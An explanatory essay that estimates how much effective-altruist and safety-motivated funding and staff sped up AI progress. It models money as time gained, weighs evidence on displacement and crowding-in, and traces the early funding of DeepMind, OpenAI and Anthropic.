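# How much effective altruist money and talent sped up AI progress: the counterfactual estimates

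## What is being estimated, and in what units

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape on British and American university campuses around 2010, and it encourages its members to give away a good part of their income. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its central organisations, defines it as a philosophy of combining compassion with evidence and reason. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes this definition to be fair to the movement before attacking it. Much of EA's money goes to global health and farm animals, but over the years many members came to regard advanced AI as a top priority, and some as the greatest danger of all.

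They worry that people will build systems more capable than themselves without knowing how to control them, or that someone will deliberately use such systems to cause harm. The worst outcome they fear is human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI escapes human control (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). For anyone who thinks this way, each extra month before very capable AI arrives is valuable because it gives researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to prepare.

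Yet people with this worry helped start and staff three of the companies that brought such AI closer. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded mainly by Elon Musk's donations, and later made ChatGPT. KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI put the company's value at $852 billion. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in early 2021. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

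How much sooner did AI advance because of these people and their money? The contributions at issue are these:

- December 2010: Peter Thiel's Founders Fund pays $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind.
- Between 2010 and 2014: Tallinn's investment fund joins two later DeepMind rounds and ends up with about 1 percent of the company.
- From 2015: Musk gives OpenAI $38 million over its first years.
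- March 2017: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommends $30 million for OpenAI, spread over three years.
- 2018 to 2020: researchers worried about AI risk work at OpenAI on the GPT language models and on training from human feedback.
- May 2021: Anthropic raises $124 million in a round that Tallinn leads.
- 2022: Anthropic raises $580 million in a round that Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, leads.
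- From 2021: Anthropic competes with the other labs, and people who share its founders' worries go on taking jobs at all of them.

Some of these amounts need qualifying. The DeepMind figure comes from Blockworks, while Business Insider reports that Thiel invested about $2.25 million, a trivial difference. The sources differ more on Musk's contribution. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, OpenAI said at its launch that he had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion, and Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million. The $38 million figure comes from the trial and also appears in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The two Anthropic sums cover whole funding rounds, including money from people with no tie to EA. Anthropic (2021) lists Eric Schmidt, the former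 head of Google, among the investors in the first round.

The items with a dollar figure total about $774 million. Microsoft alone put about seventeen times that amount into OpenAI, investing $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. An argument for a large effect therefore has to rest more on the timing of the early money, or on the people, than on the amount.

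### Who counts

The answer also depends on whose contributions count as the movement's. The clearest cases are Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who, with his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dates its funding of AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The New York Times describes Moskovitz as "deeply involved" in effective altruism, in an article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He told the paper that the couple invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that everyone at the frontier, including Anthropic, should slow down.

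Tallinn is close to the effective altruism movement, and he invests and donates because he shares its fear of AI. He and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Bankman-Fried was among the movement's best-known donors when he led the second round.

Neither Thiel nor Musk belonged to the movement, but ideas about AI safety reached both of them. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces Thiel's early AI investments to the influence of Yudkowsky, a writer who first wanted to hasten superhuman AI and later became the best-known person warning of its dangers. Yudkowsky also helped connect Thiel with DeepMind. Musk testified that a conversation with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, helped persuade him to start OpenAI. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports Musk's account that Page said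 it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived.

The founders of Anthropic are harder to classify than any of the investors. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they talked about how to find the charitable causes that would do the most good. Amodei later pledged part of his income through Giving What We Can, an organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement. He now says that he is not an effective altruist, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), a Ukrainian profile of the seven founders. Counting by membership would require deciding whether he was one in 2019. Counting by motive is easier, so "safety-motivated" here describes people whose stated reason for entering or funding AI was to reduce its dangers, and the money they provided, whatever they call themselves.

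A strict count of the dollars includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million and Moskovitz's part of the 2021 round. Adding Tallinn and Bankman-Fried brings in most of the rest. Thiel and Musk then add only about $40 million, but their money got DeepMind and OpenAI started. Including them means estimating the effect of the two labs existing at all, which can be expected to give a much larger speedup.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

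A counterfactual is what would have happened without a given grant, investment or hire. The speed-up from a contribution is how much earlier AI reaches a stated level of capability because of it, measured in days, months or years. An estimate is of little use unless it specifies that level, because a contribution can speed up one capability without affecting another.

Suppose that without Thiel's cheque, Hassabis would have needed another year to find backers. DeepMind would have opened a year late, but that delay to one firm might have set back the best AI systems of 2020 by a year, a week, or not at all.

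A lab can also release a model earlier than planned. If it does so by three months, the public sees the capability three months sooner, but the capability already existed inside the lab, and research on the next model may continue at the same pace.

The effect can also be measured in money. A contribution can increase the field's total spending, both directly and by attracting other investors. Spending is an input, so estimating how much time the extra spending saved requires a separate calculation.

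Finally, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may arrive earlier. Published estimates usually use this as their end point, and it matters most to people who fear the technology. The other three can't be converted into earlier AGI at a fixed rate. A company that starts two years early might bring AGI forward by days, while an early product launch might bring it forward by months if it leads the rest of the industry to spend billions.

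### From money to time

The simplest way to turn money into time is to treat AI progress as the running total of everything the field has spent. Suppose that this total grows at a continuous rate *g* a year, so that after *t* years it stands at *A*e^(*gt*), where *A* is the total at the start. Suppose too that some milestone, AGI for instance, needs a fixed total *K*. The field gets there at the time *T* for which

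*A*e^(*gT*) = *K*.

Now raise the input permanently by a fraction *f*, so that at every moment the total is (1 + *f*) times what it would have been. The field reaches *K* at an earlier time *T′*, for which

(1 + *f*)*A*e^(*gT′*) = *K*.

Setting the two left-hand sides equal and cancelling *A* gives 1 + *f* = e^(*g*(*T* − *T′*)), and taking logarithms gives the time gained:

*T* − *T′* = ln(1 + *f*)/*g*.

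Suppose a field's input doubles every year, so *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a contribution permanently raises that input by 5 percent. The logarithm of 1.05 is 0.049, and dividing it by 0.69 gives 0.070 years, so the contribution puts the field about 3.7 weeks ahead. That is how long the field would have taken to grow by 5 percent anyway.

The result is sensitive to *g*. Investment in large training runs grew by between 25.9 and 151.3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, so yearly doubling is well within the historical range. Growth is faster still for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

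| Yearly growth of the input | *g* | Time gained from a permanent 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9 percent (low end, investment) | 0.23 | 11 weeks |
| 100 percent (doubling) | 0.69 | 3.7 weeks |
| 151.3 percent (high end, investment) | 0.92 | 2.8 weeks |
| Tenfold (effective compute) | 2.30 | 1.1 weeks |

The faster a field is growing, the less time a given percentage increase saves. The last row refers to a 5 percent increase in effective compute, which 5 percent more money may not buy.

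Most of the contributions in the list were single payments, so treating them as a permanent rise overstates their effect. Suppose instead that the field's input rises by 5 percent for one year only, and that the year ends five years before the milestone. With yearly doubling, half of everything the field will have spent by the milestone falls in the final year, a quarter in the year before, and so on. The year of the extra money is the sixth one back, so it accounts for a sixty-fourth of the total, and 5 percent of that is one part in 1,280. At the milestone, the field spends that amount in about ten hours, so the extra money brings the milestone forward by about ten hours.

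The same burst had a much larger effect at first. At the end of that year, the field was about 13 days ahead of where it would have been, and the lead then halved every year as total spending grew. As a rule of thumb, the time gained from a single payment is its size divided by the field's annual spending when it reaches the milestone. If the field is then spending $100 billion a year, an extra $100 million spent long before brings the milestone forward by about nine hours.

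### One-time gains and changes in the growth rate

The threshold *K* does not appear in ln(1 + *f*)/*g*, so a permanent 5 percent increase brings every later milestone forward by the same 3.7 weeks, whether the milestone is next year's model or AGI in 2040. This one-time gain moves the whole curve of progress earlier by a fixed amount without changing its steepness. Money can produce such a gain if the higher spending continues. A discovery can too, if it makes all later spending 5 percent more productive and nobody else would have made it soon.

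A head start does not grow longer just because AI helps to build better AI, which is Tallinn's explanation for why progress is now exponential. If the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has already got, a field that is a month ahead goes through the same stages at the same speeds and reaches each one a month early, even if the stages come faster and faster.

To gain more than this, a contribution has to change the growth rate, *g*. If AGI is ten years off and *g* becomes 5% higher from now on, rising from 0.69 to 0.73, the field makes ten years' growth in about nine and a half years, and AGI comes nearly six months early. If AGI is twenty years off, the same change brings it forward by more than eleven months. The time gained from a higher growth rate therefore increases with the distance to the milestone, unlike a one-time gain, which stays the same.

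The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a similar line for human progress as a whole. He separates "advancements", which bring each later point forward by a set time, from "speed-ups", which alter the rate. (His "speed-up" is thus narrower than the word as defined above, which covers any gain in time, however it comes about.)

This gives a quick check on any published number. With yearly doubling, a one-time gain of a full year requires an *f* of 100 percent, meaning the contributors permanently doubled the entire field's input. A gain of three months requires 19 percent. Someone who credits a few hundred million dollars with a year or more is probably claiming, explicitly or implicitly, that the money changed the growth rate, perhaps by drawing in other investors or pushing rivals to hurry.

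### What the formula leaves out

The most important assumption is that spending is the only input. Several of the contributions in the list were people, and the formula counts researchers only by their salaries. If a dozen researchers found a method that the rest of the field would have missed for two years, their share of the payroll would be a poor measure of their effect. For this reason, forecasters who model AI progress in detail treat several inputs separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier models that track the computing power used for training and for experiments, along with the share of research tasks that AI has taken over, and use these to calculate how fast software improves.

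Other modellers use a single input and acknowledge the limits of doing so. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the growth of computing power to the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. It derives this link from growth rates, much as above, and assumes that computing power, not labour, holds research back. It notes that the result is accurate only as long as this assumption holds.

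The formula also assumes that growth stays steady until the milestone. If spending levels off first, each extra dollar is a larger share of the field's annual spending and brings the milestone forward by more. And the formula treats every dollar as equally useful, although the first $2 million for a company with no other backers may do far more than the same sum in a later round.

The last assumption is that no one else would have supplied the extra 5 percent. A contribution's displacement rate is the fraction that others would have supplied if it had been withheld, and *f* should exclude that fraction. If other investors would have put up four-fifths of the money anyway, the true *f* is 1 percent, and the 3.7 weeks shrink to about five days.

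## The argument that other investors would have paid anyway

The replacement argument is that the money would have come from somewhere else, which implies a displacement rate close to 100 percent. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both used it to explain their part in funding AI labs. People who take jobs at the labs make a similar argument, that another engineer would have filled the post.

For a company, the argument holds only if, without this investor, the founders could have raised the money elsewhere on similar terms and at about the same time, and would have done the same work with it. If all of that is true, the investor's decision affected little besides who owns the shares.

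If nobody else would have paid, the company would have stayed small or never opened. The field would then have lost what the company added, minus what its founders and staff would have done at other labs.

Worse terms usually do less damage. The founders may have to sell more of the company for the same sum, which reduces their wealth but doesn't delay their work. They may also have to accept conditions on how they run the company. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath 2026) excerpts a court filing in which Musk's lawyers described one such case. By their account, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion for OpenAI and then cut its first investment to $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft later told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. The lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had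 abandoned its charitable mission, so they had reason to choose these details.

Conditions like these also change the work. A replacement investor might have wanted products sooner and cared less about safety research, in which case the safety-motivated money slowed AI down. Or the replacement might have steered the company toward something duller and more profitable, in which case the original money sped AI up. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Howell describes a study she did with four colleagues of researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, their chance of becoming an inventor on a patent doubled, and they published less. Part of the reason was that private companies had replaced the government as funders and kept more of the results for themselves.

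### The displacement rate

Let *C* be a contribution and *d* its displacement rate. If the contributor withholds it, the company is short by

(1 − *d*)*C*.

At a displacement rate of 80 percent, other investors would have supplied $80 million of a $100 million investment, so the investment added $20 million. The speedup in the earlier example then falls from nine hours to less than two.

The $20 million is the company's gap, and the field's can be larger, because the other $80 million still exists when the original investor does pay. The people who would have supplied it find the round full and keep their money. Some of them will put it into another AI company. If half of it goes that way, the contribution leaves the field as a whole $60 million better off. Writing *s* for the share of the displaced money that stays in AI, the field gains

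(1 − *d*)*C* + *sdC*.

This weakens the replacement argument in the cases where it looks most convincing. When many investors are eager to fund AI, *d* is high, but *s* is probably high too. The argument is stronger when there is plenty of money but few AI companies worth backing, because the investors who miss out then go back to property or bonds.

### When the money comes late

If replacement money takes three months to arrive, the company carries out the same plans at most about three months late. The delay may be shorter, because chips get cheaper while the company waits and other labs publish results it can use.

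The field loses no more time than the company's wait for money or its lead over the next lab, whichever is shorter, because the frontier moves when the first lab reaches a given capability. If the company was never going to be first, its delay doesn't change that date. If it would have been first by two months, a delay of more than two months lets the next lab get there first, and the field loses two months. The replication lag, the time between one lab's result and the first comparable result elsewhere, gives a rough idea of the lead.

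All this assumes that the rivals' speed does not depend on the company. Suppose instead that the next lab was only two months behind because its researchers had read the company's papers and its managers feared falling further back, and that without the company's influence it would have been eight months behind. A three-month wait for money would then delay the field by the full three months, because the company would still arrive before its rival. If replacement money never came, the delay would be eight months, although the observed lag would suggest only two.

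A company may also fail while it waits for other investors. Founders without salaries take other jobs, their team leaves, and investors who become interested a few months later have nothing to invest in. The wait could also be much longer. *Venture Capital Response to Government Funded Basic Science* quotes Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape, as saying that private industry would not have done publicly funded work until "years later".

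### Firms that just missed a grant

Outside AI, economists have had some success in measuring how often firms find other money when one funder turns them down. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied small technology firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for early-stage grants, which are now $150,000 each. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cut-off will fall, and a separate office decides how many to fund. A firm just below the cut-off should therefore resemble one just above it in everything except the grant. If replacement money were easy to find, the two would do about equally well afterwards.

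*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of Howell's paper, found that the grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. So about half of the winners that went on to raise venture capital would not have done so without the grant. The data cover 7,436 applicant firms and $884 million in awards between 1983 and 2013, but the estimates start in 1995, when the rankings become available. The National Academies' summary of the published version gives the same rise of nine percentage points, and an increase of at least 30 percent in patents weighted by citations.

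The effect of the grants varied, and that variation matters more for AI than the average does. The grants helped the youngest firms most. They also helped more in new industries such as solar and wind than in coal and gas, and more when American venture investors were making fewer deals. Howell found no measurable effect for conventional energy firms, according to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*. Winners could apply for a further $1 million about a year later, but this much larger grant had little or no effect on their chance of raising venture capital. By then many of the good firms already had venture investors, and just over half of the firms with venture investors never applied.

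Other studies have found more displacement. Howell (2016) lists several in *Public Investment in Private R&D*, including one in which Wallsten compared 367 winners of the same kind of grant with 90 rejected firms in the early 1990s and concluded that the grants had crowded out private research spending. Cumming and MacIntosh found that government-backed venture funds in Canada displaced private capital. According to NBER, Howell's later work found that grants also seem to crowd out private investment in larger firms that win many of them. Tax credits for angel investors (rich individuals who put their own money into young companies) raised the number of such investments by about 18 percent, but did not appear to produce more high-tech firms or jobs. Many investors claimed the credit on deals they would have made anyway.

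The displacement rate in this literature appears to be low for the first money that goes to a young firm in an unfashionable field and high once a firm is established, so there is no single rate to apply to AI. On this evidence, the replacement argument is weaker for DeepMind in 2010 than for a big later round at Anthropic. The comparison is loose, because energy start-ups need expensive equipment and take a long time to reach the market, and the government asks for no shares in return for its grants. Howell also says her results do not show whether the programme raised total venture investment in energy, which would be the closer parallel to the speed of a whole field.

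Angel investors are closer to the AI case because they buy shares. Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2011), in *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance*, used records of ventures that pitched to two American angel groups, Tech Coast Angels and CommonAngels, between 2001 and 2006. At Tech Coast Angels, for example, members say whether they are interested in a venture, and its chance of getting money jumps once enough of them are. Ventures just above this threshold survived more often than those just below it and had more employees and patents, but they were no more likely to raise money later.

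This result supports only part of the replacement argument. The rejected ventures found later funding as easily as the accepted ones, but they still did worse. Kerr and colleagues suggest that angel groups' advice and contacts may matter more than their money. An investor's money can therefore be easier to replace than the other help it provides.

*The Globalization of Angel Investments*, a later study by Lerner, Schoar and colleagues with the same design, looked at 13 angel groups investing in 21 countries. Unlike the earlier study, it found that funded firms raised more money afterwards. The benefit was about the same in countries with little venture capital as in countries with a lot, which fits poorly with Howell's finding that grants do more when money is scarce.

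### Investors who want more than a profit

Safety-motivated investors resemble impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a return. Impact investors call the difference an investor makes "additionality". E.T. Jackson's *Module 10* gives Brest and Born's definition of it as an increase in a company's social outcomes "beyond what would otherwise have occurred". By this standard, however good a company is, an impact investor adds nothing by buying into it if ordinary investors would have funded it on the same terms.

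*What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) found that impact investors go to poorer areas and newer industries than other investors do, and accept more risk and longer waits. But it found only "limited support" for the idea that they fund companies that others would not.

The numbers behind this are in a critical review by Rittenberg, who is at SSTI, an American organisation whose members include publicly supported investment funds. The sample has 277 impact funds and 6,066 companies that impact investors had backed. In 60 percent of the impact investors' funding rounds, at least one traditional investor also took part, and Cole and colleagues assumed that traditional investors could have filled those rounds alone. After making some allowance for impact investors who behave differently from the traditional investors they sometimes invest with, they judged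 that about 12 percent of impact investors were adding anything to the market.

Rittenberg's main objection, which is a good one, is that a traditional investor may join a round because an impact investor found the company first or agreed to lead. Cole and colleagues looked for this by checking whether traditional investors who had worked with an impact investor changed where they invested after that partner raised a new fund, and saw no significant change. Rittenberg points out that this test would detect a lasting change of habits but miss a single deal that one investor brought to another. Under the 60 percent rule, the round that Tallinn led at Anthropic in 2021 would count as replaceable simply because Eric Schmidt was in it.

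Even when investors choose neglected companies, their money may not change what those companies do. In *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes*, Lerner, Lithell and Phillips (2023) confirmed with US census data that impact investors go to areas that traditional investors neglect, and that the firms they back hire more women and minority workers. They do not claim that the investment caused the hiring, since the funds may have picked firms that already planned it.

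### New AI labs after ChatGPT

Within AI, the best evidence for the replacement argument is how easily new labs raised money after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four of them stand out:

| Company | Started | First large sum disclosed | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | June 2023 | €105 million (about $113 million) |
| xAI | March 2023 | December 2023 | about $135 million |
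| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | September 2024 | $1 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | July 2025 | $2 billion |

Mistral was a few weeks old and had no product. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Together, the four companies raised more than $3 billion, about 26 times what Anthropic raised in its first round. If Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2023, they would hardly have needed investors who shared their worries.

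Still, these founders had unusual wealth or credentials. Musk was rich enough to fund xAI himself. Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer before she started Thinking Machines. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. A list of labs that raised large sums also leaves out founders who sought funding and got none.

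In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's leaders did not think new labs could count on funding, or at least hoped to make it harder to get. On October 1, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote to the board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, a London company known for its open image generator, or someone else did. He wrote that such a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the trial between Musk and OpenAI, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

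In another exchange that month, Altman said that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned to ask Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy OpenAI shares on that condition, according to Heath.

The emails are better evidence of what Altman wanted than of what happened. OpenAI published no open language model of that kind until 2025, and the new labs raised their money regardless. But if he was right that one lab's actions could cut off funding for others, the counterfactual is harder to estimate. Founders turned away by one investor might not have found another. If OpenAI had raised less money, more might have been available to its rivals, which would reduce OpenAI's net contribution to the field. The delay calculation assumed that rivals' speed does not depend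 on the company, and that assumption fails in this case too.

### Why 2023 says little about 2010 or 2017

By 2023, investors had watched a chatbot become one of the fastest-growing products in history. They knew that larger models trained with more computing power worked better, and that customers would pay for them. When DeepMind's founders were seeking money to pursue general intelligence in 2010, investors had none of this evidence, few of them took the aim seriously, and the founders had no product to show.

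OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell when it received the $30 million grant in 2017, so a venture capitalist could not have invested the money instead. It did not announce a company that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns, until March 2019. The replacement argument for the 2017 grant therefore depends on other donors stepping in or OpenAI changing its structure sooner.

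Altman's recollections suggest that money was scarce in those years. In the same October 2022 exchange, he said that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would", and that the company would have been in deep trouble otherwise. In a February 2023 email, he told Musk that he didn't think OpenAI "would have happened without you". The remark about Hoffman is stronger evidence, because Altman made it privately to colleagues, one of whom felt betrayed that Hoffman had started a rival lab, Inflection. In the email to Musk, he was trying to calm an angry former patron.

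According to OpenAI, Musk told it in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". If he was right about the scale, the early donations were far too small to decide the outcome unless they led to something much larger. OpenAI also had another very rich company, Amazon, as a possible partner when it first arranged to work with Microsoft, although Altman complained to Musk about how Amazon was treating OpenAI.

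The argument is also partly circular. ChatGPT did much to attract the large investments that followed, and it came from a lab that the early donors had kept going. Citing the investors of 2023 to show that the donors of 2015 to 2017 were replaceable assumes that something like ChatGPT would have appeared on time without those donors, which is a large part of what the argument is meant to prove.

### Money that attracts more money

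An early investor can also bring in later ones, which economists call crowding in. If *L* is the later money that comes only because of the first contribution, the company's net gain is

(1 − *d*)*C* + *L*.

If the $100 million from the earlier example, with 80 percent displacement, attracts another $150 million, the net gain is $170 million. That is more than the original investment, even though other investors would have covered most of it.

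The grants Howell studied show how this can happen. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm trying to make electricity from ocean waves, got its grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that testing the device with the grant money had helped. A nine-percentage-point rise in the chance of raising $1.6 million is worth $144,000 on average, about as much as the grant itself. For a $10 million round, it is worth $900,000, or six times the grant.

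Howell thinks the grant helped because firms spent the money on showing that their technology worked, not because winning it served as a seal of approval. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little to learn from a firm's having won, and nearly all of the thirty or so venture capitalists she interviewed agreed. If the same holds for AI, an early investor's reputation matters less than whether the money paid for a demonstration that convinced others.

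Investors can also bring in money through their personal contacts. Altman credited Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, with being "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done", which brought in $1 billion. If the deal would have failed without him, Hoffman helped OpenAI's finances far more through it than with his own money. But Microsoft had its own reasons to want the deal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had been dissatisfied with the company's progress in AI.

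Some of the later money would also have reached the company anyway, and some would have gone to other AI labs. Several investors may each have been necessary to the company's survival, so adding up their separate effects can credit them with more than the company achieved.

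## DeepMind's early money, 2010 to 2014

The replacement argument looks weakest for DeepMind. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis recalls that when its founders started in 2010, "almost nobody was working in AI, and everyone thought AI was a dead end". If the first investors had refused, it is hard to say who would have replaced them.

### How Hassabis reached Thiel

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky. Legg was the most open about sharing Yudkowsky's worries. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, he called AI his "number one risk for this century". Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders.

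Thiel helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The "singularity" is the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to keep up. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation. In August 2010 he gave a talk there, mostly as a pretext for meeting Thiel. The talk was about how neuroscience could guide the building of AGI, and its opening slide showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time.

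According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day to pitch DeepMind. Thiel and his firm then agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

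Altman has credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded. The introduction itself probably made little difference, because Hassabis was already speaking at a conference that Thiel paid for and had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. Yudkowsky's indirect influence would have been harder to replace, because he had helped get Thiel interested in AI and his institute ran the conference, which brought investors like Thiel together with people who wanted to build AGI.

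Thiel's motive was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Hodson reports that Thiel said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. His investment therefore counts as safety-motivated money only if it is judged by Yudkowsky's influence on him rather than by his own motive.

### Could anyone else have paid?

By Hodson's account, the first round raised £2 million, so Thiel supplied 70 percent of it. At the price Thiel paid for his stake, the whole company was worth about $5 million. Google bought it for $650 million just over three years later.

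Sebastian Mallaby, author of the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, thinks the founders accepted such a low price because they had no choice. "There was no plan B," he said at a launch event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. He said nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

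Another story from the biography supports him. David Gammon, an angel investor, would invest only if the founders also pitched to his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was 14. The founders agreed, and the family voted unanimously to invest, according to The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*. Hassabis later said he could not have started the company without Gammon. If he needed both Gammon and Thiel, the effects of their investments overlap.

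The company may not have depended so completely on these two. People who tell the story of a success tend to remember the start as more desperate than it was. Hassabis also chose to spend a year preparing for a single investor, who had never invested outside the United States, according to a 2017 talk by Hassabis quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). He had made a lot of money as a teenager from *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold millions of copies, so he might have been able to start with a smaller team.

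The accounts mostly describe general scepticism in 2010 rather than identifying who turned Hassabis down. One prominent AI researcher told him that his idea was "just nonsense". London's investors had been no help with his previous company, a games studio he started in the late 1990s. Mallaby says one of them took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader.

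The displacement rate for this first round was probably low, which fits Howell's finding that early grants help the youngest firms most. Even so, DeepMind might have failed without Thiel, or it might only have started a year or two late, smaller and with different owners.

### The round that nearly failed

Tallinn's fund joined only DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, as he has pointed out, although writers often name him alongside Thiel as one of the company's original backers. At the price Google paid for DeepMind, the fund's 1 percent stake was worth about $6.5 million. Musk also invested, after Hassabis told him over lunch at SpaceX that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars.

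In its third round, in 2013, DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million and was counting on Founders Fund as its main investor. Late in the process, Founders Fund went back on a promise to invest $10 million, The Breakdown reports. Accounts differ on whether it then invested nothing or still put in about $9 million without leading the round.

Its reasons are also in dispute. Mallaby says that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was. *Book review*, an assessment of the biography, says instead that by late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012. If Thiel did think so, he was leaving partly because others had begun to value a company he had bought into cheaply.

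Horizons Ventures, which invests the private fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, stepped in as a replacement and invested $13.6 million, according to Mallaby's biography. DeepMind had at first offered Horizons' founder, Solina Chau, only $2.5 million of the round, and she had wanted more. Even so, the round closed at a little over $25 million, about two-fifths of the target, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll.

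Replacement money existed by 2013, but it came at the last minute and covered only part of the funding gap. DeepMind could also have sold itself by then, as Google and Facebook had both been trying to buy it since the end of 2012, according to Metz and colleagues. Without Chau, Tallinn and the other investors in the third round, it would most likely have been sold earlier and on worse terms, and the research would have continued under a new owner. Tallinn's money probably made little difference to the speed of the research, because his stake was small and Chau wanted a larger one than DeepMind first offered her.

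Hodson wrote in 2019 that DeepMind had plenty of cash when it sold itself to Google in January 2014, and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for the research by making games. This seems to contradict the payroll story, but both may be true, since the third round had brought in new money before the sale. Mallaby is the better source on how bad things got, because Hassabis told him that nearly running out of money was "deeply scary" but declined to speak to Hodson.

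### Deep learning without DeepMind

By the time of the sale, large companies were already spending heavily on deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Google had started a deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2012 the group became known for a network that learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos.

The stronger push came from the University of Toronto. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, showed that their network, AlexNet, could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million to join. Hinton held an auction instead, as Metz and colleagues describe, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part. DeepMind soon dropped out, and the other three raised the price until Hinton stopped the bidding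 at $44 million and chose Google.

That price, for hiring three people, was about 20 times what Thiel had put into DeepMind. DeepMind had no part in AlexNet, and the auction would have gone much the same way without it because it could not afford to keep bidding. So the early money probably made very little difference to image recognition.

Google's purchase of DeepMind was part of the same rush. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who first wrote to Hassabis, was assembling a "set of teams" to work on AI, and DeepMind was to be one of them. According to *Book review*, Musk may have drawn Larry Page's attention to the company by boasting of his investment in it. Google would probably have bought other teams if DeepMind had not existed.

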